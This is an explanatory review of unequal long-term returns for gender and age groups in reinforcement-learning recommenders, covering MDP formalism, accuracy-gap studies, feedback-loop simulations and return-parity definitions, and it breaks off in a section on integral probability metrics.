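# Unequal long-term returns across gender and age groups in reinforcement-learning recommenders, and the alignment of state visits as a remedy

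## What is a return gap in a recommender that learns by trial and error?

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, songs, short videos or products, for users. Most recommenders work by prediction. As De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca explain in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a model estimates how likely a user is to click, watch or buy each item, and the platform shows the items with the highest estimates. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting and observing the rewards that follow. A recommender trained this way instead tries to earn the most total reward from a user over a whole session or longer. This total, with later rewards counting for less, is called the return.

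A return gap, or return disparity, is the difference in average return between two groups of users of the same recommender. If women's return averages 8 and men's 9, the gap is 1. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a fairness criterion, return parity, which is met when the gap stays below a chosen limit.

### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

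The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward r(s, a). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. *Recommendation Fairness* (Zhang and Wang, 2021) applies this model to a video service, where the state describes the user and the current context, the action is a video, and the policy is the recommender.

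*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) models a music feed this way. The state is the user's history, including songs the user searched for without any recommendation. The action is the next track. The reward is 1 if the user taps "like" and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 times the fraction of the track the user listens to, so it lies between 0 and 1.1. The track and the user's reaction are then added to the history to form the next state.

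The state has to include the history because the next state in an MDP depends only on the present state and action. Engineers usually shorten the history. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) keeps a numerical summary of the user's interests, along with the most recent items and the user's reactions to them. A longer history holds more information, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with its length.

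### Return, visitation and occupancy

Write rₜ for the reward at step t, counting from zero. The return of a policy π is

η^π = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E denotes the average over everything that chance decides, including the starting state. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in this case, so a user who gave a reward of 1 at every step would have a return of 10.

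The same quantity has a second form, and the theory of return gaps rests on it. Instead of following rewards through time, one can ask where users spend their time. The state visitation distribution is the discounted share of time in each state:

μ^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s).

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The occupancy measure splits each state's share among the actions that the policy takes there:

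ρ^π(s, a) = μ^π(s) π(a | s).

Every visit to state s with action a earns r(s, a), so adding up rewards by state and action gives the same total as adding them up by time:

η^π = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ r(s, a) ρ^π(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. A group's return therefore depends on two things only, what each situation is worth and how much discounted time the group's users spend in it.

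### Why platforms look past the next click

A recommender that always shows the item a user is most likely to click can lose the user early. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares methods in a simulator trained on logs from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. A conventional ranking model had the highest click rate, 0.59, but the shortest sessions, about two requests long. A standard reinforcement-learning method had a click rate of 0.41, but its sessions lasted more than five requests. The paper's own method had a click rate of 0.50 and sessions of nearly thirteen requests.

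Simulated gains of this size shrink with real users. In the simulator, Li and colleagues' method raised watch time more than sixfold over the ranking model. When they ran it on Kuaishou's live short-video feed in November and December 2024, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. They consider even the retention gain highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

The live test in *RecoMind*, by Ben Ayed and colleagues at Pinterest, comes closer to isolating the value of a longer horizon. It compared two policies across 40 million users of a video platform. One ranked videos by the predicted chance that the user would save the video now, and the other by the predicted discounted sum of such chances over the session, with γ = 0.75. The second policy raised saves by 3.69% and the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. The team also reports, without figures,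 that diversity and fairness metrics did not change.

Commercial recommenders have used reinforcement learning since at least 2019. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live YouTube experiments from that year, in which one change to the training method raised viewing time by 0.85% while the number of videos watched fell slightly. The largest recently documented deployment is OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, which combines next-item prediction with reinforcement learning. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that it handled about a quarter of the queries on the company's main apps. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), OneRec's successor, which also learns from real users' reactions, raised time spent in the two apps by a further 0.467% and 0.741%. Those gains reflect both a new architecture and new training, so they do not isolate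 the effect of reinforcement learning.

The label "reinforcement learning" also covers recommenders with no long horizon. Matveev and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning in OneRec aligns the recommender with a reward model, that is, with the ranker's own scores, and does not optimise long-term reward. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose how much weight each predicted reaction gets in ranking Pinterest's home feed, but it sets the discount factor γ to 0, so the return is just the immediate reward. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix homepage generator whose supervised version beat the existing system in a live test, while the reinforcement-learning version had not yet gone online.

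Some platforms optimize for long-term engagement without full reinforcement learning. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) add the discounted sum of a user's later saves and downloads in the same session as an extra training target for Pinterest's ordinary ranking models. They avoid full reinforcement learning because it needs a great deal of interaction data and must choose among an enormous number of items, and because a reward designed for search may not suit notifications.

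De Pasquale and colleagues call reinforcement-learning recommenders "largely experimental" and not yet widely deployed. That seems right for the industry as a whole, although a few very large platforms run them. Even fewer systems optimise a discounted return over many steps, which is what makes a return gap more than a gap in immediate reward.

### How one policy serves two groups differently

Chi and colleagues model each demographic group with its own MDP. The two MDPs have the same states, items and γ, but may differ in starting states, transitions and rewards. Any one of these differences is enough to make the groups' returns differ, even when every user faces the same policy.

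Suppose a service first became popular among students. Older users join later and start with short histories, in states where the recommender has little information. Or suppose two users with the same history see the same film, and one comes back the next day while the other gradually stops using the service. If the second reaction is more common in one group, that group's transitions are worse.

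Rewards can also differ because some groups give less explicit feedback. Under the music reward above, a listener who finishes a track and taps "like" yields 1.1, while one who finishes it without tapping yields 0.1. If older listeners tap less often, their measured return is lower even if they enjoy the music just as much. A return gap is a gap in recorded reward, so it reflects a gap in satisfaction only to the extent that the reward tracks satisfaction equally well in both groups.

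Training can widen the return gap. A policy that maximises the average return over all users weights each group by its size, so when two groups in the same state want different things, the policy tends to favour the larger group's preference. De Pasquale and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. When a model is less accurate for some users, they receive less relevant recommendations and engage less, which increases their initial disadvantage.

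A shared policy can still distinguish between the groups if the state includes the user's group. OneRec's inputs, for example, include age and gender. A policy is group-aware if it is allowed to use this information and group-blind if it is not.

Return gaps concern fairness to users. Other research studies fairness to items and the people who make them, usually by measuring exposure, which is how often and how prominently the system shows an item. Zhang and Wang cite work that divides items by popularity and limits how unequal their exposure may become over time. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfect predictor of users' tastes would not guarantee fairness to items, because attention concentrates at the top of a ranked list, so small differences in score become large differences in visibility. Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. For example, a music service could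 give every artist the same exposure and still bore one group of listeners far more than another.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a user is always either engaged (reward 1) or bored (reward 0). Everyone starts engaged, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A bored user becomes engaged again at the next step with probability 0.5. Whatever the system recommends, an engaged user stays engaged with probability 0.9 in group A and 0.8 in group B. The groups differ only in this probability.

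The engaged share of each group can be calculated step by step. At step 2, for example, group A's share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86.

| Step | Discount weight | Group A engaged | Group B engaged | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 0.089 |

An audit of only the first recommendation would find no gap between the groups. The gap appears in later steps and accumulates, so the return gap is the sum of the last column over all steps.

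To get that sum exactly, let V be the return of a user who is engaged now and W the return of one who is bored now. A bored user earns nothing at this step and then moves to either state with equal probability:

W = 0.9 × (0.5V + 0.5W), so W = 0.81818V.

An engaged user earns 1 and then either stays engaged or becomes bored:

Group A: V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9V + 0.1W) = 1 + 0.88364V, so V = 1/0.11636 ≈ 8.59.

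Group B: V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8V + 0.2W) = 1 + 0.86727V, so V = 1/0.13273 ≈ 7.53.

Since everyone starts engaged, these are the two groups' returns, and the gap is about 1.06.

The visitation distribution leads to the same answer. Let x be the discounted share of time that a group spends engaged. The starting step carries a tenth of the total weight, and everyone is engaged then. The other nine tenths belong to later steps, each of which is one transition on from the step before:

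Group A: x = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.5(1 − x)) = 0.55 + 0.36x, so x = 0.55/0.64 ≈ 0.859.

Group B: x = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.8x + 0.5(1 − x)) = 0.55 + 0.27x, so x = 0.55/0.73 ≈ 0.753.

Only engaged time earns a reward, so the identity for η^π reduces to 10x, which again gives 8.59 and 7.53. The whole gap in this example comes from the difference in how much time the two groups spend engaged.

Small changes to the example show how each of the other two sources produces a gap. If both groups have A's transitions but group B starts bored, B's return is W, about 7.03, and the gap is 1.56. If both groups have A's transitions and starting state, but an engaged user in group B yields a reward of only 0.9, B's return is 7.73 and the gap is 0.86, even though the two groups spend the same share of time engaged.

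The size of the gap also depends on the discount factor, γ. In the original example, setting γ to 0.75, the value in *RecoMind*, gives returns of 3.57 and 3.23, a gap of about 0.35. At γ = 0 the gap vanishes because only the first step counts. A return gap is therefore hard to interpret without its discount factor and reward scale. The earlier gap of 1.06 is about a tenth of the highest possible return in that case, which is 10.

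No policy could close this gap, because recommendations here don't affect who gets bored. In a real service they do, so a platform can change how much time each group spends in the better states by changing what it recommends.

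## Do recommenders serve gender and age groups unequally, and does the gap widen?

Good evidence shows that recommenders often predict some groups' choices better than others'. The evidence that these gaps grow as a system learns from its own recommendations comes mostly from simulations. Very few studies have tested whether reinforcement learning in particular causes or widens them.

Most of these studies measure accuracy, not return. In an offline test, researchers hide some of each user's past choices, have the recommender rank items for that user, and check how high the hidden items rank. This is close to measuring immediate reward, the case γ = 0, and it leaves out a recommendation's effect on the user's later states. An accuracy gap is therefore only indirect evidence of a return gap.

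### Accuracy gaps in film and music recommenders

Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, asked whether users of different ages and genders get similar utility from a recommender. One of their datasets, MovieLens-1M, holds about a million film ratings by 6,040 people who joined the MovieLens site in 2000. The other records how often some 360,000 users of the music service Last.fm played each artist.

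*The Demographics of Cool* (Ekstrand and Pera, 2017), an earlier poster on the same data, describes the kinds of algorithm involved. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everyone. The others use collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's choices from those of other users. One recommends items similar to those the user already chose, one uses the choices of the 30 most similar users, and one represents each user and item by 40 numbers learned from the data.

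Studies in this area usually score recommenders by normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG adds 1/log₂(i + 1) for each hidden item at rank i of the list, then divides the sum by the highest possible sum. If a user has one hidden film, the score is 1 when the film comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0 when it is missing from the list.

Ekstrand and colleagues found differences between demographic groups on both datasets, which sometimes corresponded to group size and sometimes did not. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson later repeated the study in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2022). They say that the original study found a significant gender difference on MovieLens and a significant age difference on Last.fm, but in their abstract they say it found a gender difference on both datasets.

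On MovieLens, men got better recommendations than women. They also rate more films, and a longer history makes a user's preferences easier to predict. The researchers try to remove that effect in an analysis notebook published by Boise State University. They predict each user's NDCG from the number of films the user rated, subtract the prediction from the actual score, and compare the remainders between groups. Men still score higher, and the differences between age groups also remain.

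The direction of a gap can depend on how researchers choose the hidden items. Popular items make up much of an ordinary test set, so a recommender scores better by suggesting them, and the largest group has the most influence on which items are popular. Ekstrand and Pera repeated their test with a procedure that samples by item to neutralise popularity. Accuracy was then substantially higher for several of the smaller groups, especially age groups, than for the larger ones. Ekstrand and Pera leave open which procedure better reflects what users experience. Both procedures count a recommended film as a failure if the user would have loved it but never rated it. The tests are therefore better evidence that accuracy differs between groups than of which group gets worse service.

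Neophytou and colleagues ran a different algorithm, alternating least squares, on the same two datasets. It described each user and item by 50 numbers. They hid 20% of each test user's items, generated 1,000 recommendations per user, and repeated the test on five sets of users. This time both gender and age made a significant difference on both datasets. Men had higher NDCG than women, but on two alternative measures the gender difference was not significant on Last.fm, and on MovieLens it was significant on only one.

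Accuracy also fell with age. The original study's age brackets had obscured this on Last.fm because some held very few people. When Neophytou and colleagues split the listeners into seven groups of roughly equal size, accuracy declined gradually from the youngest group to the oldest. Last.fm's users are young, so the oldest group included everyone aged 34 or over, and the result provides little evidence about people in their sixties or seventies.

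The size of these gaps is harder to determine because the study plots them without giving numbers. In the preprint, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) report significance levels for gender of about 0.0007 on Last.fm and 0.000005 on MovieLens. These levels make chance an unlikely explanation for the gaps but don't measure how large they are. The Last.fm test covered about 25,000 users, enough to detect a small difference.

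Usage predicts accuracy much better than gender or age does. Neophytou and colleagues trained a model to predict each user's NDCG from demographics, usage and the popularity of the user's choices. Usage came out as the strongest predictor, popularity next, and age ahead of the other demographic attributes. Usage itself differs between groups. The preprint divides Last.fm listeners into seven bands by total plays:

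| Last.fm group | Share in the lowest usage band | Share in the highest usage band |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or under | 11% | 17% |
| Aged 34 or over | 24% | 9% |
| Men | 13% | 16% |
| Women | 16% | 11% |

Lower usage could therefore explain part of the lower accuracy for women and older listeners. But people may also use a service less because its recommendations suit them badly. Neophytou and colleagues warn of the same feedback loop as De Pasquale and colleagues. If that happens, adjusting for usage removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

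The team measured how popular each user's items were with a "pop-index", the largest p such that p% of the user's items have also reached p% of other users. On MovieLens, accuracy rose with this index. On Last.fm, accuracy was high at both ends of the index, for listeners with mainstream tastes and for those with unusual ones. The team suspects that repeat listening explains the difference, since a music recommender can do well by suggesting artists a listener already plays.

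Popularity bias, the tendency to over-recommend popular items, can also affect men and women differently. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that most of the algorithms tested gave women more biased results than they gave men. The algorithms that amplified popularity less were not necessarily less accurate.

### Recommenders built on language models

Newer recommenders use large language models, which can take a user's history as text and write a list of titles. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (*Stairway to Fairness*, 2025) tested four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on films, music and jobs. They gave each model up to ten earlier items and ten examples of later choices, then scored ten recommendations by NDCG. They divided users by three attributes at once, such as gender, age and whether the person works.

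The most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, averaged 0.231 on MovieLens when the prompt left out demographics. It averaged 0.166 for the worst-served quarter of groups, and the best and worst groups were 0.188 apart. On Last.fm, it averaged 0.462 overall and 0.240 for the worst-served quarter, and the best and worst groups were 0.604 apart.

Those ranges overstate the systematic gaps because the smallest MovieLens group had two users and the smallest Last.fm group had one, and a single user's score depends heavily on luck. The average for the worst-served quarter has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Adding gender, age and the third attribute to the prompt generally made little difference to accuracy or fairness, but Ministral-8B's average on the music data fell from 0.310 to 0.208.

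Rampisela and colleagues also found far more inequality among individuals than between groups. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone scores the same and approaches 1 when a few people have all the accuracy. For GLM-4-9B on MovieLens, the index was 0.130 between groups and 0.705 between individuals. Part of the individual figure is noise, since about 62% of the users got no hit in their ten recommendations. Even so, a recommender could close the gap between groups and still serve many members of both groups badly.

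More recently, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) measured a gender gap directly in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*. They trained Llama-3-8B to recommend MovieLens films to 3,620 men and 1,375 women. They hid one film per user and counted how often it appeared among ten recommendations. The hidden film appeared for 12.47% of users overall, and the rates for men and women differed by 0.45 percentage points.

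Men outnumber women in the training data. When Goksu and colleagues took half of the examples from each gender, keeping the total at 99,900, the overall hit rate fell to 11.32% and the gender gap rose to 1.21 points. A likely reason is that the extra examples came from the same 1,375 women, so they added no data about other women. Balancing by age, with a split at 35, narrowed the age gap and largely preserved accuracy.

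The gender figures are uncertain. With one hidden film per user and groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so neither 0.45 nor 1.21 is clearly distinguishable from chance. Each configuration also had only one training run. The experiment does not establish that balancing harms women, but it also does not support the idea that equal group sizes are enough to remove a gap.

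Other recent tests measure how much a demographic label changes a model's recommendations. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six families of open models pairs of prompts with the same history that differed only in a statement such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". They scored the change in the ranked list from 0 (identical) to 1 (no items in common). Most scores fell between 0.40 and 0.98, and race produced larger changes than gender or age.

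*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) reports that stating a user's age generally changed recommendations more than stating their gender, perhaps because developers have worked harder on gender bias. *HALF* (2025) measures the overlap between two lists as the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both. When asked for recent titles, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged an overlap of only 0.231 between its lists for demographic and neutral prompts. The overlap for minors was 0.224, barely below that average.

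A model may also change its list simply because the prompt was reworded. Goksu and colleagues reworded their requests without adding demographic information, and the average overlap between lists was 0.749 even after they trained the model on varied wordings. More importantly, a different list is not necessarily a worse one. These label tests measure how much a word changes the list, and a model could ignore the word and still predict women's choices less well than men's.

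There is substantial evidence of a gap at a single point in time, but the studies are not fully independent because almost all of them use MovieLens-1M. Researchers have relied on this dataset from Ekstrand and Pera in 2017 to Goksu and colleagues in 2026 because later MovieLens releases omit demographic information. Much of what they know about gender gaps in recommendation therefore comes from the same 6,040 people who signed up in 2000.

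### What repeated retraining does to users' profiles

A recommender's suggestions influence what people choose, and those choices become its next training data. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop on MovieLens-1M in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. The dataset has 753,769 ratings from 4,331 men and 246,440 ratings from 1,709 women, so women were 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings.

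In each round of the simulation, the team trained a recommender on 80% of the current ratings and produced a list for every user. Each simulated user then accepted each item with probability e^(α × rank), where α is negative, so only the item's position in the list mattered. With α = −0.5, the probability would be 61% for the top item and 8% for the fifth. The team then estimated a rating for each accepted film, added it to the user's profile unless the film was already there, and retrained the recommender.

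They ran 20 rounds with each of three algorithms. One used similar users' ratings, one was a factorisation model trained to rank chosen items above others, and one recommended the most popular films that the user had not seen. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three.

Suppose the recommended films are more popular on average than the films in the data by θ. If the data hold D ratings and users accept K recommendations, the average popularity in the data rises by θK/(D + K), so the next recommender learns from data that lean further toward popular films. The speed of this shift depends on K. If every user accepted one new film per round, K/(D + K) would be about 0.006 at the start, so each round would raise the average only slightly.

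To follow users' tastes, Mansoury and colleagues turned each profile into a distribution over 18 film genres. They measured change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(g) log(P(g)/Q(g)),

where P(g) and Q(g) are the shares of genre g in two profiles. The divergence is zero when the profiles match and grows as they move apart.

Both men's and women's profiles drifted from where they began, and women's drifted significantly further under every algorithm. The distance between the two groups' genre distributions fell sharply because women's profiles moved toward the initial population average, which men's ratings dominated. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average.

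This is evidence of unequal distortion, but not of a widening gap in satisfaction. The simulated users chose films by rank alone, so they had no underlying tastes that could make them reject an unsuitable one. Mansoury and colleagues say they measure a change in how the system represents preferences, not in the preferences themselves. They suggest that a recommender may then miss what users want, but they do not measure accuracy or reward for each gender over the 20 rounds.

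Group size may not fully explain the difference either. The men had rated an average of 174 films each and the women 144. Adding the same number of films changes a shorter profile more, so women's profiles could drift further even if the recommender treated everyone identically. A simulation with equal profile lengths would help separate the two effects.

More recently, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) also found concentration when they repeatedly retrained recommenders on Amazon shopping data in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Individual shoppers' purchases became more diverse, but purchases as a whole became less diverse as demand concentrated on a few popular items. With some recommenders, shoppers also became more alike. These results describe shoppers in general, so they do not show that one gender or age group loses more.

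### How one group can disappear from a platform

Feedback can also change who remains in the data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this a sampling feedback loop. In their example, a speech-recognition product works badly for non-native speakers, so those speakers stop using it, and the developer has even less data to improve it for them.

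They illustrate the loop with a simulated platform of 1,000 users and a single item, such as a video. Interest in the item runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. A model predicts each user's interest from past clicks, without using group membership, and recommends the item if the prediction is above 0.5. Users who get the recommendation stay, and the others leave.

A new user replaces each one who leaves. The probability that the new user belongs to group 1 equals group 1's current share of the platform. This represents people's tendency to join services used by others like them. Group 2 began with 504 users. After 10,000 steps it had 89, or 8.9% of all users, and its share then stayed at about that level.

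The final figure follows closely from the assumptions. If interest has a bell-shaped distribution with the team's standard deviation of 0.15, about 91% of group 1 and 9% of group 2 have interest above 0.5. A platform with one item keeps the people who like that item. A real service has many items, and a user can tolerate some bad recommendations before leaving. The simulation shows that a group can almost vanish even when it starts at half the users and the model never sees group labels, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

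It also shows why auditing only current users can mislead. The members of group 2 who remain have a strong interest in the item, so their average satisfaction can look similar to group 1's, even though most of the harm has fallen on people who are no longer in the data. A return that counts the rewards lost after a user leaves would include that harm, provided the audit follows everyone who started.

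Feedback sometimes corrects a recommender's errors. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, both groups are equally interested on average, but the system at first underestimates group 2's interest by 0.2. New clicks gradually reduce this error to nearly zero over 50,000 steps. In a third simulation, recommendations change users' actual interests. People who already like the item come to like it more and the others come to like it less, so the difference between the groups grows. Whether a gap widens depends on what the feedback changes, and these simulations don't show which effect dominates on a real platform.

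### The missing test of reinforcement learning

None of the results above isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Ekstrand, Neophytou and Mansoury, each with colleagues, tested algorithms that learn to predict choices or ratings, and the model in Pagan and colleagues' simulation predicts a click. None of these systems was trained to maximise a long-term return, so a gap can arise without reinforcement learning.

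Reinforcement learning could plausibly widen or narrow the gap between groups. Optimising for long-term return rewards a policy for keeping users whom a recommender focused on immediate reward would lose, but maximising the average return still tends to favour the larger group. The policy also determines which items users see, so it can learn only from their reactions to those items.

Chi and colleagues' return-parity experiments, which use film and book ratings, measure gaps in long-term return. But a gap under a reinforcement-learning policy does not show that reinforcement learning caused it. To test that, researchers would need to compare the policy with a recommender that has the same data, items and reward but no long horizon, measuring both groups' returns over the same period.

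Ben Ayed and colleagues came close to this design with a live test at Pinterest that compared short-term with longer-term ranking. But they gave no figures for their fairness metrics, so readers cannot tell how large a change in the gap between gender or age groups the test could have missed.

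## How is equal return defined, and what produces a gap?

Chi and colleagues count two groups' returns as equal when they differ by no more than a chosen limit, ε. They also prove a bound that traces any larger gap to differences in the groups' rewards, the policies they face or the states in which they spend their time.

### Return parity

Call the groups 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the reward functions of their two MDPs. No reward exceeds R in absolute value. The platform may use a separate policy for each group, π₀ and π₁, or a single policy for both. If η₀ and η₁ are the resulting returns, ε-return parity holds when

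Δ = |η₀ − η₁| ≤ ε.

A service that bored everyone equally would meet this condition. Chi and colleagues therefore use it as a constraint on the usual goal of a high return:

maximise λη₀ + (1 − λ)η₁, subject to Δ ≤ ε,

where λ is group 0's share of the population. Suppose group 0 makes up 80% of users and a platform has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Return, group 0 | Return, group 1 | Gap | Weighted return |
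|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Y | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Z | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

With no limit on the gap, the platform picks X. With a limit of ε = 1, it picks Y, which raises the smaller group's return but lowers the larger group's. With ε = 0, only Z meets the limit. Group 0's return is 3 lower under Z than under X, and group 1's is no higher. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down. For some pairs of MDPs, no policies meet the limit.

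A given limit on the gap is stricter when γ is higher. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 allows a gap of a tenth of the highest possible return at γ = 0.9, but only a hundredth at γ = 0.99.

### Why rules for single decisions can fail

Most fairness rules in machine learning apply to one decision at a time. Demographic parity, for example, requires a bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines whether such rules help disadvantaged groups once the decisions have had time to take effect.

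The model covers one round of lending. An applicant's credit score rises after repayment, falls after a default, and on average stays the same after a refusal. The bank maximises profit subject to a fairness rule, and it can set a different score threshold for each group. A group suffers "active harm" if its average score falls.

Liu and colleagues ran this model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18% of the population and white borrowers as 82%. They assumed repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan to someone who repays with probability p therefore changes their score by 75p − 150(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 2/3.

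The bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs for their expected score to rise. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it profits only when p, the chance of repayment, is above 4/5. A bank that cares only about profit then lends only to people whose scores will probably rise. Liu and colleagues prove that such a bank never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan profitable to the bank also raises the borrower's expected score.

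Demographic parity removes this protection. To equalise approval rates, the bank had to approve more Black applicants than it would have for profit alone. White borrowers brought in most of the business, so the shared approval rate stayed close to the most profitable one for white applicants. In the simulation, the bank lent to so many Black applicants with poor odds of repayment that the group's average score fell.

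The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that demographic parity no longer lowered the average. Another rule, equality of opportunity, requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. It caused no active harm in either simulation, although Liu and colleagues prove that it can in other settings. Because the changes in score are assumed, the simulations show that a fairness rule can backfire but not how often.

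Liu and colleagues also apply their model to advertising, which is closer to recommendation. People who see an advertisement for something that doesn't interest them may become even less interested. Similarly, a video service that showed a new series to equal shares of two groups could drive away more people in the group that likes it less.

Return parity accounts for these later losses because the return includes them. But it compares the groups only with each other, so both could decline together from where they began without violating it.

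If the process has only one step and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, a group's return is the model's accuracy for that group. Return parity then becomes accuracy parity, as Chi and colleagues point out. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) lists the same rule as "overall accuracy equality". The difference in hit rates that Goksu and colleagues measured between men and women is a one-step return gap of this kind, where the action is a list of ten films and the reward is 1 if the list includes the hidden film.

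### Was the definition new?

Chi and colleagues describe their paper as, to their knowledge, the first to study return disparity in MDPs, but the definition of equal return is older. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) required two groups to receive equal average rewards over discounted time, within a tolerance of ε.

The two versions are nearly equivalent. Wen and colleagues use a single MDP whose state includes the person's group, which can represent the same situations as two separate MDPs. They also divide returns by the total discount weight, so their gap is 1 − γ times the return gap. In the engaged/bored example, a return gap of 1.06 would be 0.106 on their scale.

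Wen and colleagues also separate the decision-maker's reward from the individual's. A bank earns profit, for example, while an applicant gets a loan. This makes their definition more general than return parity, which applies to whatever reward the policy maximises. On a video platform, their definition would allow the policy to maximise watch time while the fairness rule equalised a separate measure of satisfaction across groups.

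Chi and colleagues cite this work but object that its algorithms do not scale to complex tasks. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two definitions as similar. Chi and colleagues' paper is therefore original more for its bound and training method than for the idea of equal returns.

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) summarises an even earlier definition, by Jabbari and colleagues in 2017. Under that definition, an algorithm may favour one action over another only if the favoured action leads to a higher long-term reward. The rule compares actions, so it does not directly protect against a gap between groups.

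Later researchers have varied the comparison in ways that can change the verdict:

- **State by state.** Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, use a definition from Satija and colleagues that compares the groups' returns from the same state. Suppose both groups have group A's transitions in the engaged/bored example, but group B starts bored. Two users in the same state then have the same prospects, so this test finds no gap. Return parity averages over each group's actual starting states and finds a gap of 1.56.
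- **Step by step.** In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), the fairness constraint must hold at every step. Return parity lets gaps cancel over time. At γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 for one group now offsets an extra 1.11 for the other group at the next step.
- **Task by task.** *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives each group its own transitions and policy, but it requires similar returns on each of several reward functions. A service could apply this to watch time and explicit ratings separately, so that an advantage in one would not hide a disadvantage in the other.

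### Measuring how differently two groups spend their time

Chi and colleagues' bound includes a distance between the groups' state visitation distributions. For this they use integral probability metrics (IPMs). Choose a class F of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. For each function, compare its average over the states that one group visits with its average over the states that the other group visits. The IPM is the largest difference that any function in the class produces:

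d_F(P, Q) = sup |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|, over all f in F,

where P and Q are the two distributions and sup stands for the largest value, or the limit if no function reaches it.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, show how different classes lead to different well-known distances:

| Functions in the class | Resulting distance |
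|---|---|
| Slope of at most one | Wasserstein-1 distance |
| Values between −1 and 1 | Total variation distance |
| Norm of at most one in a kernel space | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) |

If each distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. MMD uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two states are, to compare the average similarity within each group with the average similarity between the groups.

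IPMs suit recommenders better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mansoury and colleagues used to measure changes in users' genre profiles. That divergence is infinite if one group visits a state that the other never visits. The Wasserstein-1 distance stays finite as long as the states are a finite distance apart, and it is small if they are close together. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also found IPMs easier to estimate from samples, especially when states have many dimensions. MMD has a direct formula, while the Wasserstein-1 distance requires solving an optimisation problem.

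They also relate IPMs to how well a classifier can guess a user's group from a state the user visited. If the IPM is small, no classifier built from the functions in F can do this well.

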